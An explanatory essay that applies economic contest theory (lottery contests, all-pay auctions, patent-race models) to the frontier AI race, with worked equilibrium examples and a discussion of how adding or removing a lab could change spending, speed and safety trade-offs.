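# How the number of contestants changes effort in a race, from contest theory to frontier AI

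## What does contest theory measure, and what would count as effort in an AI race?

Contest theory is a branch of economics about rivals who spend resources to win a prize and cannot recover what they spent if they lose. Its founding papers, by Gordon Tullock in 1967 and 1980 and Anne Krueger in 1974, dealt with rent-seeking, in which firms put resources into winning government favours, such as a monopoly licence, instead of into making things. Economists have since applied the same models well beyond rent-seeking. Konrad's *Strategy in contests* lists marketing, lawsuits, job promotions, elections, sport, war, and research and development among the uses.

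How much rivals spend depends partly on how many of them there are. Adding or removing a frontier lab, one of the few developers able to train AI models at or near the best current capability, could therefore change how hard the others race. Any prediction from contest theory depends on what counts as effort, and AI has several possible measures that do not always rise and fall together.

### An everyday contest

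Researchers who apply for grants are in a contest. Schweiger (2023), in *Can't We Do Better?*, surveyed applicants for public energy-research funding in Austria and estimated that a typical application takes its partners 52 working days in total. In the one funding round with a known acceptance rate, about 17% of applications succeeded, so applicants as a group spend about 300 working days for each funded project. These figures are rough, because 85 people completed the survey and the 52 days come from adding up median answers for an average team.

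The teams are the contestants, the grant is the prize, and the days are the effort. As Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024) explain in *Experimental Research on Contests*, economists use "effort" for any resource, such as money, time or staff, that the contestant cannot get back whatever the result. The five teams in six that fail have used up their days just as the winner has, whereas losing bidders in an ordinary auction keep their money.

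A contestant's valuation is what winning is worth to that contestant. It can include more than the official prize. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, count the scientific value of the project and the prestige or promotion that a grant brings. Economists call a contestant with a higher valuation stronger, and greater ability has the same effect as a higher valuation. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, show that a team that can write an equally good application at half the cost will compete exactly like a team of ordinary skill that values the grant twice as much. This is because only the size of the prize relative to the cost of effort affects the decision.

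Each contestant wants to maximise its chance of winning times its valuation, minus its effort. That chance depends on what the other contestants do, so economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each contestant, in which no contestant can gain by changing only its own choice. They use the equilibrium to predict where behaviour settles. It may leave every contestant worse off than if all had agreed to make less effort.

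The prediction is most credible where people have had time to learn. Gross and Bergstrom say their analysis best fits long-standing grant schemes, because applicants there can draw on experience. A few companies running a race once have much less experience to draw on.

### Two rules for choosing the winner

The contest success function is the rule that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning. Two versions of it dominate the literature.

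In a lottery contest, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, as if each unit of effort were a raffle ticket. If one team spends 30 days on its application and its only rival spends 10, the first team has a three-quarters chance of winning. In an all-pay auction, the contestant with the highest effort wins for certain, and no contestant gets its effort back. The team that spends 30 days would certainly beat a rival that spends 10 but lose to one that spends 31.

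Most real contests lie somewhere between the two, and a family of rules named after Tullock connects them. These rules raise each effort to a fixed power before working out the shares. With a power of zero, effort makes no difference and the winner is picked at random. A power of one gives the lottery contest, which experimenters use most, according to Chowdhury and colleagues. In the example of 30 days against 10, a power of two lifts the stronger application's chance to 90%, and a power of five lifts it above 99%. As the power approaches infinity, the rule becomes the all-pay auction. Raising the power makes a contest more decisive and less noisy, meaning that luck beats effort less often.

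In a lottery contest between two people who each value the prize at 100, each spends 25 in equilibrium, for a total effort of 50. Each wins half the time and comes out 25 ahead on average. If one of them spent 35 while the other still spent 25, that person's average gain would fall to about 23. Spending 15 would reduce it to 22.5.

No such pair of fixed amounts exists in the all-pay auction. If both planned to spend 40, either could spend 41 and win for certain. If the bidding climbed towards 100, one would do better to spend nothing. The other would then cut its spending to almost nothing, which would tempt the first back in. Baye and colleagues show that in equilibrium the contestants must randomise. In this example each picks an amount between 0 and 100, all equally likely. Someone who spends 60 wins 60% of the time and so breaks even on average, as they would with any other amount in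 that range. Expected total effort is 100, which is twice the lottery figure and equal to the full value of the prize.

Decisive contests do not always draw more effort. If the second contestant values the prize at only 20, the formulas in Mealem and Nitzan's *Contest effort* give a total effort of about 17 in the lottery contest and 12 in the all-pay auction. A big gap between rivals weakens competition badly when the highest effort always wins, and less when a lower effort can still win. With two contestants, the lottery draws more total effort once the stronger values the prize at more than roughly 2.4 times what the weaker does.

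So statements about rivals and effort often hold under only one of the two rules. The exclusion principle, by which barring the strongest bidder can raise expected total effort, is a theorem about the all-pay auction. Applying it to AI requires a view on how decisive the AI race is. The all-pay auction would fit better if a slightly better model brought its developer nearly all the customers, while the lottery contest fits better if several labs with comparable models can each hold part of the market. Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* that the lottery formula can also describe each contestant's share of a divisible prize, with no luck involved.

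### Individual, total and best single effort

"Competition increases effort" can refer to at least three measures of effort. Individual effort is what one contestant spends, total effort is the sum over all contestants, and the best single effort is the most that any one contestant spends.

In a made-up example, three teams spend 40, 30 and 20 days on their applications, 90 in total. When a fourth team joins, the others see their chances shrink and cut back to 32, 25 and 18 days, while the newcomer spends 20. Total effort rises to 95 days, but each of the original teams does less, and the most that any one team spends falls from 40 days to 32.

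Whether total effort or the best single effort matters more depends on the purpose. An official who sells a favour to the highest briber keeps every bribe, so total effort is the official's income. A company that runs a design competition and builds only the winning design cares mostly about the best single effort. In an AI race, the choice depends on where one thinks the danger comes from. If an accident at any lab could harm everyone, the labs' risks add up and total effort is the natural measure. If the danger depends on how capable the world's most advanced system is at a given date, the best single effort is a better guide, and many mediocre followers add little to it.

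People also disagree about whether they want effort high or low. Mealem and Nitzan describe both cases. A contest designer may profit from effort, as the bribe-taking official does, and will then set the rules to maximize it. In rent-seeking, effort produces nothing, so society wants as little of it as possible. Similarly, technology firms use contest platforms such as Kaggle to get work from freelance programmers, whereas a research funder, as Gross and Bergstrom observe, would like applicants to spend as little time as possible on proposals and get back to doing science.

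If a certain change in the field of contestants is proved to raise total effort, an organiser selling a prize should therefore make the change, while a regulator worried about a dangerous race should prevent it. Much of the literature is written from the organiser's point of view, so a reader concerned about AI risk will often have to reverse its recommendations.

Completely reversing them would also be a mistake, because AI research produces useful things as well as risks. Corchón remarks that a planner who cares about social welfare would stop many fights over monopoly rights but might subsidise contests in research and development. AI development resembles both, and someone who fears the race may want to reduce effort but not eliminate it.

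### What could stand for effort in an AI race

Money is the obvious candidate for effort in an AI race. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026 ahead of selling shares to the public. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), the company spent $8.95 billion on compute (the chips, data centres and power that AI needs) and related infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Not all of that is effort in the contest sense, since compute that serves paying customers earns its cost back directly. An estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) is that at most 27% of the spending went to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds, went to training, research and internal use. This larger part is much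 closer to what contest theorists mean by effort.

A lab that loses the race can't recover what it spent on a finished training run. Contracts for future capacity also tie a lab down. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report, based on an earlier confidential draft of the filing, that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade and that about 80% of this was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. But a lab that fell behind could still use its chips to serve customers with a second-best model. The loser therefore probably gets something, unlike in the textbook contest, and this should make labs compete somewhat less desperately than the simplest contest models imply.

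Effort could also mean speed, which is arguably what people worried about a race have in mind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI able to automate the engineering of machine learning and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among customers, research into more capable models, and safety research. The share it gives to capabilities research determines how soon it reaches the end of this period. In the baseline case, halving that share from 50% to 25% of compute delays arrival from 18 months to about 22. The delay is small because extra research compute has diminishing returns in the model, and a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. Gan takes the main inputs from a hypothetical scenario and does not estimate them, so the exact months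 deserve little weight. Still, the result suggests that a large change in spending may mean a small change in speed.

The difference between these measures of effort also matters for policy. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord does not limit how fast labs develop AI. In the model, it does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as before.

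Giving up safety work also counts as effort. A lab that cuts its testing short or moves chips from safety research to capability research sacrifices safety for a better chance of winning, though the sacrifice doesn't appear in its accounts. Labs in Gan's model cannot do this, because the model fixes safety at 5% of compute and any extra research takes compute away from customers. Other models let labs trade safety for speed directly.

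A lab that spends a billion dollars bears the cost itself, but when a lab skips a safety test, much of the expected harm falls on everyone else. The standard theory assumes that contestants bear the cost of their own effort, which restrains them. If a lab bears only a third of the expected harm from the risks it takes, the rescaling argument of Baye and colleagues implies that it will compete in risk-taking like a lab that bears all of the harm but values the prize three times as highly.

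### How far the theorems carry over

A theorem about effort applies to AI only to the extent that one of these candidates behaves like effort in the model. Research spending probably comes closest, but even for spending, two assumptions look doubtful.

One assumption of contest theory is that a contestant's effort raises its own chance of winning and lowers everyone else's. Labs seem to believe this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a statement that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI systems to improve their successors. A company writing to investors has reasons to stress how hard it must compete, so this is better evidence of what Anthropic wants them to believe than of how the race works. The assumption weakens when one lab's published findings help its competitors, because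 part of its effort then improves their chances. In the extreme case that Gan considers, where every lab publishes everything immediately, no lab can get ahead and the contest disappears.

The other shaky assumption is that the prize stays the same size however hard the contestants try. Corchón's framework lets the prize grow with the contestants' combined merits, which suits a market that expands as models improve. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any one lab destroys the prize for every lab. Effort then shrinks the expected prize for the whole field, so results derived for a fixed prize cannot be applied directly.

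## How do individual and total effort change as equal rivals are added?

Standard models give exact figures for how effort changes with the number of equally strong contestants competing for a fixed prize. In most of them, adding a rival reduces each contestant's effort but raises total effort or leaves it unchanged. Both patterns have exceptions, which depend on when contestants spend their effort, what they know about each other and how luck affects the result.

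### The lottery contest

Suppose n contestants each value the prize at V. One of them spends x while the others spend Y between them. Its chance of winning is its share of total effort, so its expected gain is

V · x/(x + Y) − x.

One more unit of spending always costs one unit. In return it raises the chance of winning, and calculus puts the value of that rise at V · Y/(x + Y)². The contestant should spend more while this value is above 1 and less when it is below 1, so at its best choice

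V · Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

Since the contestants are alike, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all spend the same x. The others then spend Y = (n − 1)x, and total effort is nx. Putting these into the condition gives V(n − 1)x/(n²x²) = 1, and therefore

x = (n − 1)V/n².

Total effort is n times as much, or (n − 1)V/n. Each contestant wins one time in n and comes out V/n² ahead on average. With a prize worth 100, the results are:

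| Contestants | Each spends | Total effort | Each one's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

A lone contestant needs only a token effort, because any amount is the whole of total effort. Adding a second contestant has the largest effect, raising total effort by 50. The third adds 16.7, the fourth 8.3, and the next six together only 15.

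A contestant increases its effort when it gains a first rival, but later rivals lead it to reduce that effort. Solving the condition above for x gives a contestant's best reply to the others, √(VY) − Y, which rises until their total spending Y reaches a quarter of the prize's value and then falls. With two contestants, each faces a rival who spends 25, exactly where the best reply peaks. If a third joined while the first two kept spending 25 each, the newcomer's best reply would be about 21. Each of the original two would then face total spending of 46 and cut back to about 22. After a few smaller adjustments, all three settle at 22.2.

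In a more decisive Tullock contest, total effort reaches the value of the prize with fewer rivals. Raising the power in the success function from 1 to 1.5 multiplies everyone's effort by 1.5, so two contestants spend 75 in total and three spend 100. Since the prize is worth 100, three contestants only break even on average. With four, the formula would give a total of 112.5. Contestants would rather stay out than lose money on average, so the formula no longer describes an equilibrium.

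### The all-pay auction

Baye and colleagues prove that in an all-pay auction between equal contestants who know each other's valuations, expected total effort equals the value of the prize, V, whether there are two contestants or more. If the prize is worth 100, each contestant's average effort falls from 50 with two contestants to 33.3 with three and 10 with ten.

Average effort doesn't show how contestants' behavior changes as rivals are added. In the equilibrium where all of them follow the same strategy, a contestant who spends x must expect to win back exactly x. It wins only if all n − 1 rivals spend less, so if G is the chance that any one rival does, V · Gⁿ⁻¹ = x. The chance that a contestant spends less than 1 is therefore 1% with two contestants, 10% with three and about 60% with ten. In a large field, most contestants spend next to nothing and one occasionally spends a great deal.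 The highest single effort also falls, from an average of 66.7 with two contestants to 60 with three and 52.6 with ten.

But equal contestants need not behave alike. Baye and colleagues show that with three or more there are infinitely many equilibria. In one of them, the third contestant never spends anything, and the other two compete as if it did not exist. In another, it stays out half the time and otherwise spends between 25 and 100. Counting the times it stays out, it spends about 29 on average, and the others spend about 35 each. Expected total effort is 100 in every equilibrium, so the theory predicts the total but not how much a particular newcomer will spend. Even the prediction for the total fails when one contestant values the prize more than all the others do.

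### When valuations are private

Contestants often know their own valuation but can only guess their rivals'. Suppose each valuation is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each contestant knows only its own. Nobody needs to randomise in this all-pay auction, because rivals can't predict each other's spending anyway. In equilibrium, a contestant with valuation v spends

b(v) = (n − 1)/n · vⁿ.

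To derive the formula, suppose that every rival follows some rule b under which a higher valuation means more spending. A contestant with valuation v could spend b(z), the amount the rule sets for a valuation of z. It would beat each rival with probability z and all of them with probability zⁿ⁻¹, so it would gain v · zⁿ⁻¹ − b(z) on average. The rule is an equilibrium only if z = v is always the best choice. This requires b to rise at the rate (n − 1)vⁿ⁻¹, and adding up these increases from zero gives b(v).

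| Contestants | Effort if v = 0.5 | Effort if v = 0.75 | Effort if v = 0.9 | Average total effort | Average best single effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.281 | 0.405 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.281 | 0.486 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.047 | 0.237 | 0.492 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.314 | 0.818 | 0.450 |

When a third contestant joins two others, a contestant who values the prize at 0.5 cuts its effort by a third, from 0.125 to 0.083, but one who values it at 0.9 increases its effort from 0.405 to 0.486. The first would have beaten one rival half the time but beats two only a quarter of the time, so it has less reason to try. The second still beats both rivals 81% of the time, but the better of two rivals is likely to be closer behind it than a single rival would be, so holding back is riskier.

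Adding a third contestant raises effort among those with valuations above 0.75 and lowers it among those below. This threshold rises to about 0.89 for the fourth contestant and 0.94 for the fifth, so each addition motivates a smaller group at the top and discourages everyone else. A contestant with a valuation of 0.9, for example, tries harder when the fourth arrives but less hard when the fifth does.

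A similar split appears when rivals become stronger instead of more numerous. Hopkins and Kornienko (2007), in *Cross and Double Cross*, show that stronger rivals in an all-pay auction lead bidders with low valuations to bid less and those with high valuations to bid more. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, where only the winner pays, all bidders bid more aggressively.

In this private-valuation version, the best single effort rises with the number of contestants because each newcomer might value the prize very highly, whereas it falls when valuations are known and equal. The equal-valuation model therefore suggests that a new AI lab will reduce the leading effort if it values the prize as much as the others do, while the private-valuation model suggests that the lab will raise it if it might value the prize more than anyone else does.

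### Paying up front or paying as you go

In a research race, the number of rivals also affects how long the race lasts. *Market structure and innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms that compete to make a discovery. Each firm's investment determines its rate of success, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the combined success rate, so the race closely resembles a lottery contest. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) examines this link.

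In Loury's model, each firm makes its whole investment at the start. As more firms join, each invests less, but the first discovery still comes sooner on average because more firms are trying.

*Market structure and innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) reworks Loury's article of the same main title by changing when firms pay. Each firm pays a fixed cost at the start and then a running cost until one of them succeeds. Under this assumption, each firm invests more as the number of firms grows.

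Rivals make it likely that the race will end early. In Loury's model this only hurts a firm, because it has already spent its money and now has less chance of winning. In Lee and Wilde's model a firm also stops spending when the race ends, so a rival reduces its expected costs as well as its expected winnings. Rivals also make it riskier to go slowly, since a firm with no rivals can take its time looking for a cheap solution, but a firm with several may lose the prize if it waits.

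To compare the two models, suppose the prize is worth 100, firms don't mind waiting for it, there is no fixed cost, and spending x gives a firm a success rate of √x/10 a year. A firm working alone that spent 16 would succeed after two and a half years on average. In Loury's model x is a single payment, while in Lee and Wilde's it is spending per year.

| Firms | Loury: each pays at the start | Loury: years to first success | Lee and Wilde: each pays per year | Lee and Wilde: each pays over the whole race | Lee and Wilde: years to first success |
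|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 1.41 | 11.1 | 16.7 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 1.00 | 16.0 | 13.3 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 0.82 | 18.4 | 10.7 | 0.58 |

In this example, the two models differ less than their main results suggest. When a rival joins, Lee and Wilde's firms spend faster, but the race shortens so much that each firm's total spending falls, as it does in Loury's model. As the field grows from two firms to four, the firms' combined spending rises in both models, from 25 to 37.5 in Loury's and from 33.3 to 42.9 in Lee and Wilde's. Whether "each firm invests more" therefore depends on whether investment means the rate of spending or the total amount spent.

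Some of Loury's conclusions still hold after the change in timing. In both models, each firm invests more than would be best for society because it ignores the harm to its rivals' chances. This result excludes any benefit of the discovery that the firms don't capture, which is large for many inventions.

Sah and Stiglitz give a third answer in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*. In their model, the number of research projects in the whole market and the effort spent on each do not change with the number of firms. They also conclude that the market does less research than would be best for society.

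### Which version fits AI development?

AI labs face both kinds of cost. A lab that signs a contract for computing capacity years ahead commits its money before it knows how the race will go, as in Loury's model. Most of Anthropic's reported commitments are of this kind. Once a lab has the chips, it can decide month by month how many to use for research and how many for customers. Research then costs the lab revenue for as long as the work continues, which is closer to Lee and Wilde's running cost.

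A new lab could therefore lead existing labs to put more of their present chips into research, because a slow lab is now more likely to be overtaken. But they might sign smaller contracts for future computing capacity, because their chance of winning has fallen. If so, the race would speed up at first, and the effects of lower investment would appear only later. This is a conjecture from simple models and could easily be wrong about the size of either effect.

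Lee and Wilde's result also depends on the race having an end. Their firms stop spending when one of them succeeds, but AI development may have no such moment. If the labs that come second keep spending to catch up, adding rivals no longer shortens the time each lab has to spend, which removes one of the reasons to spend faster.

Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's do both predict that the first success comes sooner when there are more firms. For someone worried about the speed of AI development, this may matter more than how much any one lab spends. But both models assume that each firm's luck is independent of the others', so a fourth firm's chances add fully to those of the first three. Labs that try similar methods will tend to succeed or fail together, so a fourth lab would speed up the first success by less.

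### How the shape of luck changes the result

The lottery contest assumes a particular kind of luck, but Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, allow other kinds. In their model, contestants are equally able, each one's result is its effort plus its luck, and the best result wins. Ryvkin and Drugov find that every prediction about how the number of contestants affects individual or total effort can be reversed by choosing a different distribution of luck.

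Extra effort changes the outcome only when a contestant is almost tied with its best rival. The more rivals there are, the luckier the best of them is likely to be, so a near tie happens only if the contestant is very lucky too. Individual effort therefore depends on how common very good luck is. If all amounts of luck within some range are equally likely, near ties are equally likely with any number of rivals, and individual effort does not change. If luck follows a symmetric bell curve, individual effort is the same with three contestants as with two and falls after that. If great luck is more common than moderate luck, individual effort rises as rivals are added.

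Total effort depends on the hazard rate of luck, which is the probability that a contestant's luck is close to a given level, given that it is at least that level. With a bell curve, the hazard rate keeps rising as luck increases, because someone who is already very lucky is unlikely to be much luckier. With a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the Pareto distribution economists use for large fortunes, it falls, because someone who is already very lucky may well be far luckier.

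Ryvkin and Drugov prove that total effort rises with the number of contestants if the hazard rate rises and the cost of effort is at least as convex as a quadratic, meaning that doubling effort at least quadruples its cost. Total effort falls if the hazard rate falls, the cost is no more convex than a quadratic, and at least two contestants are certain to take part. The proofs also require luck to vary enough for an equilibrium in fixed amounts of effort to exist, a condition that becomes harder to meet as the field grows.

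Several examples with quadratic costs show the range of outcomes:

- With exponentially distributed luck, which has a constant hazard rate, total effort is the same for any number of contestants from two upwards.
- With log-normal luck, whose hazard rate first rises and then falls, total effort can rise and then fall as contestants join.
- With one heavy-tailed distribution and a prize worth 1, total effort is 2/(n + 1). It drops from 0.67 with two contestants to 0.5 with three and 0.18 with ten.

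Ryvkin and Drugov think heavy tails are common in innovation, because most attempts fail and a few succeed enormously. If AI research works this way, an additional lab could reduce total effort. There is little evidence to test this. The one experiment they know of that varied the distribution of luck used only light-tailed distributions, and total effort rose with the number of contestants under all of them.

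There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the heavy-tail result applies to AI labs. The lottery contest is equivalent to a contest in which the best result wins and luck multiplies effort instead of adding to it. Luck in that version has a very heavy tail, yet total effort rises with every new contestant, so heavy tails alone do not determine whether total effort rises or falls. The heavy-tail result could apply if a lucky discovery is worth the same to every lab, whatever it spends, because luck then adds to effort. But it seems more likely that a better training method brings more to a lab with a bigger training run. In that case luck multiplies effort, and total effort may well rise as labs are added.

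When luck affects the results, as it does in research, more contestants also mean more chances of an exceptional result. But each contestant may try less hard. In one case that Ryvkin and Drugov calculate, the loss of effort outweighs the extra luck over a range of field sizes, so the best result gets worse as contestants join and improves again only when the field is larger.

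## Why do only the two strongest compete when contestants are unequal?

In an all-pay auction, adding an equal rival spreads the same total effort over more contestants. But if contestants value the prize differently and know one another's valuations, only the two strongest spend anything, however many others there are. In *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, Hillman and Riley (1989) used such a model to explain why so few groups compete for political favours, and why they spend so little compared with what the favours are worth.

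### How the two strongest bid

Suppose three contestants value the prize at 100, 60 and 55. None will spend more than its own valuation, so the first could win for certain by spending slightly more than 60, and gain about 40. In equilibrium it randomises its spending between 0 and 60, and every amount it might pick must give it the same average gain of 40.

If the first contestant spends b, it wins whenever the second spends less. Writing F₂(b) for the chance of that, we need 100 · F₂(b) − b = 40, which gives

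F₂(b) = (40 + b)/100.

As b approaches zero, this chance approaches 40%, so the second contestant must spend nothing 40% of the time. The rest of the time it picks an amount between 0 and 60, with every amount equally likely.

The second contestant earns nothing if it spends nothing, and its other choices must be equally good, so it breaks even on average whatever it spends. If F₁(b) is the chance that the first contestant spends less than b, then 60 · F₁(b) − b = 0. So F₁(b) = b/60, which means the first contestant is equally likely to spend any amount up to 60.

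For any valuations v₁ > v₂ > v₃, the first contestant spends v₂/2 on average. The second stays out with probability 1 − v₂/v₁ and spends (v₂/2) · (v₂/v₁) on average. Expected total effort is therefore

(v₂/2)(1 + v₂/v₁).

In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale reach the same total by working out how often each contestant wins. With valuations of 100 and 60, the first contestant wins 70% of the time and the second wins 30%. They spend 30 and 18 on average, for a total of 48.

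The strongest contestant's average effort depends only on how much its closest rival values the prize. If the first contestant valued the prize at 200 instead of 100, it would still spend 30 on average. But the second would stay out 70% of the time and spend only 9 on average, so total effort would fall to 39. A bigger lead discourages the follower, so the leader wins more often for the same average effort.

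An organiser could recover the lost effort by handicapping the leader. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Contests* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2012) shows that the best handicaps in an all-pay auction put the two strongest contestants on equal terms, and that total effort then equals the average of their valuations. With our numbers, total effort would rise from 48 to 80, though still only the two strongest would compete.

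### Why the third contestant stays out

If the third contestant spends b, it beats the first with probability b/60. Even if it had to beat only the first, that chance at a prize worth 55 would be worth 55b/60, or about 92 cents for each dollar spent. It must also beat the second, which lowers its chance of winning. By spending 30, for example, it would beat the first half the time and the second 70% of the time, so it would win 35% of the time. That chance is worth about 19, so it would lose about 11 on average.

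The first contestant's bidding lets someone who values the prize at 60 just break even, so anyone who values it less would lose money by bidding. The contestant who values it at 55 therefore stays out, as would one who valued it at 59 or 5.

A contestant who valued the prize at 61 could spend 60, almost certainly win and still gain. It would become the second strongest, and the contestant with a valuation of 60 would drop out. A newcomer therefore changes this contest only if it is strong enough to displace one of the top two. If a newcomer with a valuation of 80 joined our three, total effort would rise from 48 to 72, and still only two contestants would compete.

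A cap on each contestant's effort can bring the third contestant in. Che and Gale study an all-pay auction with such a cap. If the cap is 18, all three contestants exert exactly 18 in equilibrium, because anyone who exerted less would lose for certain. Each wins a third of the time, which is worth 18.3 to the weakest, slightly more than the effort of 18. Total effort is 54, compared with 48 without a cap, but the best single effort falls from an average of 36 to 18.

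The cap has this effect because it stops the strongest contestant from outspending everyone else. Che and Gale suggest that limits on what each firm spends on research and development could likewise raise total spending and bring an innovation sooner. A cap on each AI lab's computing power might do the same, although someone who worries mainly about the largest single system could still find it worthwhile.

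### When two contestants tie for second place

If the second and third contestants both value the prize at 60, there are infinitely many equilibria. Baye and colleagues show that in all of them, on average, the first contestant gains 40 and the other two break even, but the contestants' efforts vary from one equilibrium to another.

If the third contestant becomes as strong as the second, total effort stays the same or falls slightly. In one equilibrium, the third contestant still stays out and total effort remains 48. In another, the two tied contestants behave alike. Each makes no effort about 63% of the time and averages about 10, while the first contestant's average falls from 30 to 26. Total effort is then about 46.4, the lowest in any equilibrium.

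The first contestant spends less because each of the two tied contestants now has to beat the other as well as the first. If the first kept bidding as hard as before, the tied contestants could not both take part without losing money.

Exact ties are unlikely in practice, and the smallest difference in valuations brings back the single equilibrium in which the weaker of the two stays out. Ties matter mostly because economists often model a strong incumbent facing several identical challengers. Baye and colleagues say this set-up is common in work on regulation, research races and politics, and that a 1988 book by Hillman wrongly concluded that only two contestants could take part in it.

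### When luck also matters

In a lottery contest, weaker contestants have more reason to join, because a small effort always buys some chance of winning. The condition for the best choice in a lottery contest still holds when each contestant has its own valuation v. If X is total effort, it gives

x = X(1 − X/v).

A contestant is therefore active only if its valuation exceeds total effort. Adding up the efforts of m active contestants gives

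X = (m − 1) / (the sum of 1/v over the active contestants).

To find out who is active, we can start with the two strongest contestants and add the others in order of strength. If the first two value the prize at 100 and 60, total effort is 37.5. A third contestant who values it at 55 joins, because 55 is more than 37.5, and total effort rises to 44.6. A fourth would join only if it valued the prize at more than 44.6.

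| Valuation | All-pay auction: average effort | All-pay auction: chance of winning | Lottery contest: effort | Lottery contest: chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 70% | 24.71 | 55% |
| 60 | 18 | 30% | 11.45 | 26% |
| 55 | 0 | 0% | 8.44 | 19% |
| Total | 48 | 100% | 44.6 | 100% |

When the other two contestants spend $37.50 between them, the third contestant's first dollar buys a chance of winning worth about $1.47, compared with less than 92 cents in the all-pay auction.

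*Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang, 2002) solves the lottery contest for any number of unequal contestants. It also shows that a spending cap, which can raise total effort in a two-bidder all-pay auction, doesn't do so in a lottery contest.

Franke and colleagues explain the difference between the two contests as a trade-off. The all-pay auction makes the two strongest contestants compete fiercely but keeps everyone else out, while competition in the lottery is milder and the pressure comes from having more contestants. With our numbers, the all-pay auction draws slightly more total effort.

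When the third contestant joins the lottery contest, the first raises its effort from 23.4 to 24.7, while the second cuts its effort from 14.1 to 11.4. *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations* (2006) proves that adding a contestant to such a contest increases the share of the prize's value that effort uses up, though each contestant's own effort may rise or fall.

This happens because a contestant's best reply peaks when its rivals' combined spending is a quarter of its own valuation. For the first contestant the peak is at 25, and its rivals spend only about 20 even after the third joins, so it responds by trying harder. For the second the peak is at 15, and its rivals were already spending more than that, so it responds by cutting back.

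The third contestant drops out, though, if we raise the power in the Tullock rule slightly, from 1 to 1.2. With the higher power, 30 days of effort against 10 wins 79% of the time instead of 75%. In equilibrium the first two now spend about 27 and 16, and the third would lose money on average if it spent anything. A power above 1 makes small efforts less effective, which hurts the weakest contestant most.

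The prediction that only two will compete can hold even in a fairly noisy contest, where the highest effort doesn't always win, if the third contestant is well behind the first.

### Several prizes, head starts and hidden valuations

*All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2008) extends the all-pay auction to several identical prizes, of which each contestant can win one. If all valuations differ, the number of active contestants is exactly one more than the number of prizes. The weakest active contestant breaks even on average, and each of the others gains on average the amount by which its valuation exceeds the weakest one's. With two prizes, all three of our contestants compete. The third, with a valuation of 55, breaks even, while the first gains 45 on average and the second 5. A fourth contestant with a valuation of 50 would stay out.

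In Siegel's model, contestants can also differ in more than how much they value the prize. In one example, three firms lobby for a monopoly worth the same to all of them. Two are better at lobbying, but the third already has a good reputation, so its first steps towards influence are cheap. If they are cheap enough, all three firms spend money, even though there is only one prize. The third firm still only breaks even, and total effort is the same as it would be without it. If its head start is so large that overtaking it would cost the others more than the prize is worth, it wins and nobody spends anything.

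Weaker contestants also take part when valuations are private. In the earlier private-valuation model, with three contestants and valuations now running from 0 to 100, a contestant who values the prize at 55 spends about 11, because both rivals might be weaker. If the rivals' valuations are actually 100 and 60, they spend about 67 and 14. The strongest always wins in this model, so the third contestant's effort is wasted, but that contestant can't know this in advance.

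Total effort in this case is 92, almost twice the 48 that the same three contestants would spend if they knew each other's valuations. This comparison overstates how much secrecy raises effort, because it assumes that one contestant has the highest possible valuation. Averaged over all the valuations the three might have, total effort is 50.

### What this would mean for a third-placed lab

If the AI race were an all-pay auction for one prize with known valuations, the third-place lab would spend nothing trying to win, so shutting it down would not slow the others. Subsidizing it would not speed them up either, unless the subsidy lifted it past the second-place lab, which would then drop out.

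More than two labs are spending heavily on frontier models, so either at least one of the assumptions is wrong or some of the labs are making a mistake. The most doubtful assumption is that a single prize goes for certain to whoever makes the most effort. If the labs instead divide the market, as in a lottery contest, or compete for several prizes, a third lab has a reason to compete. In the lottery version, the third lab also makes the leader try slightly harder.

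The assumption that valuations are known is weak too. The value a lab places on winning depends on how profitable it expects advanced AI to be and how long its investors will wait, and rivals can only guess at both. Two labs with valuations of 60 and 55 may each think it is the stronger. If so, both will compete, and the one that is wrong will lose money on average.

The two-contestant result would matter more if the market became more decisive, for example because the first lab to automate AI research pulled far ahead. Judging by the calculation with a power of 1.2, the change might not need to be large. A third-placed lab that expected this change but did not expect to be first would do better to stop trying to build the best model and instead earn what it could from its existing models.

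## When does removing the strongest contestant raise total effort?

In the all-pay auction with valuations of 100, 60 and 55, the third contestant stays out and the second makes no effort 40% of the time. If an organiser bars the strongest contestant, the other two are closely matched and both compete hard. Expected total effort rises from 48 to 52.7, even though the barred contestant had made the most effort on average.

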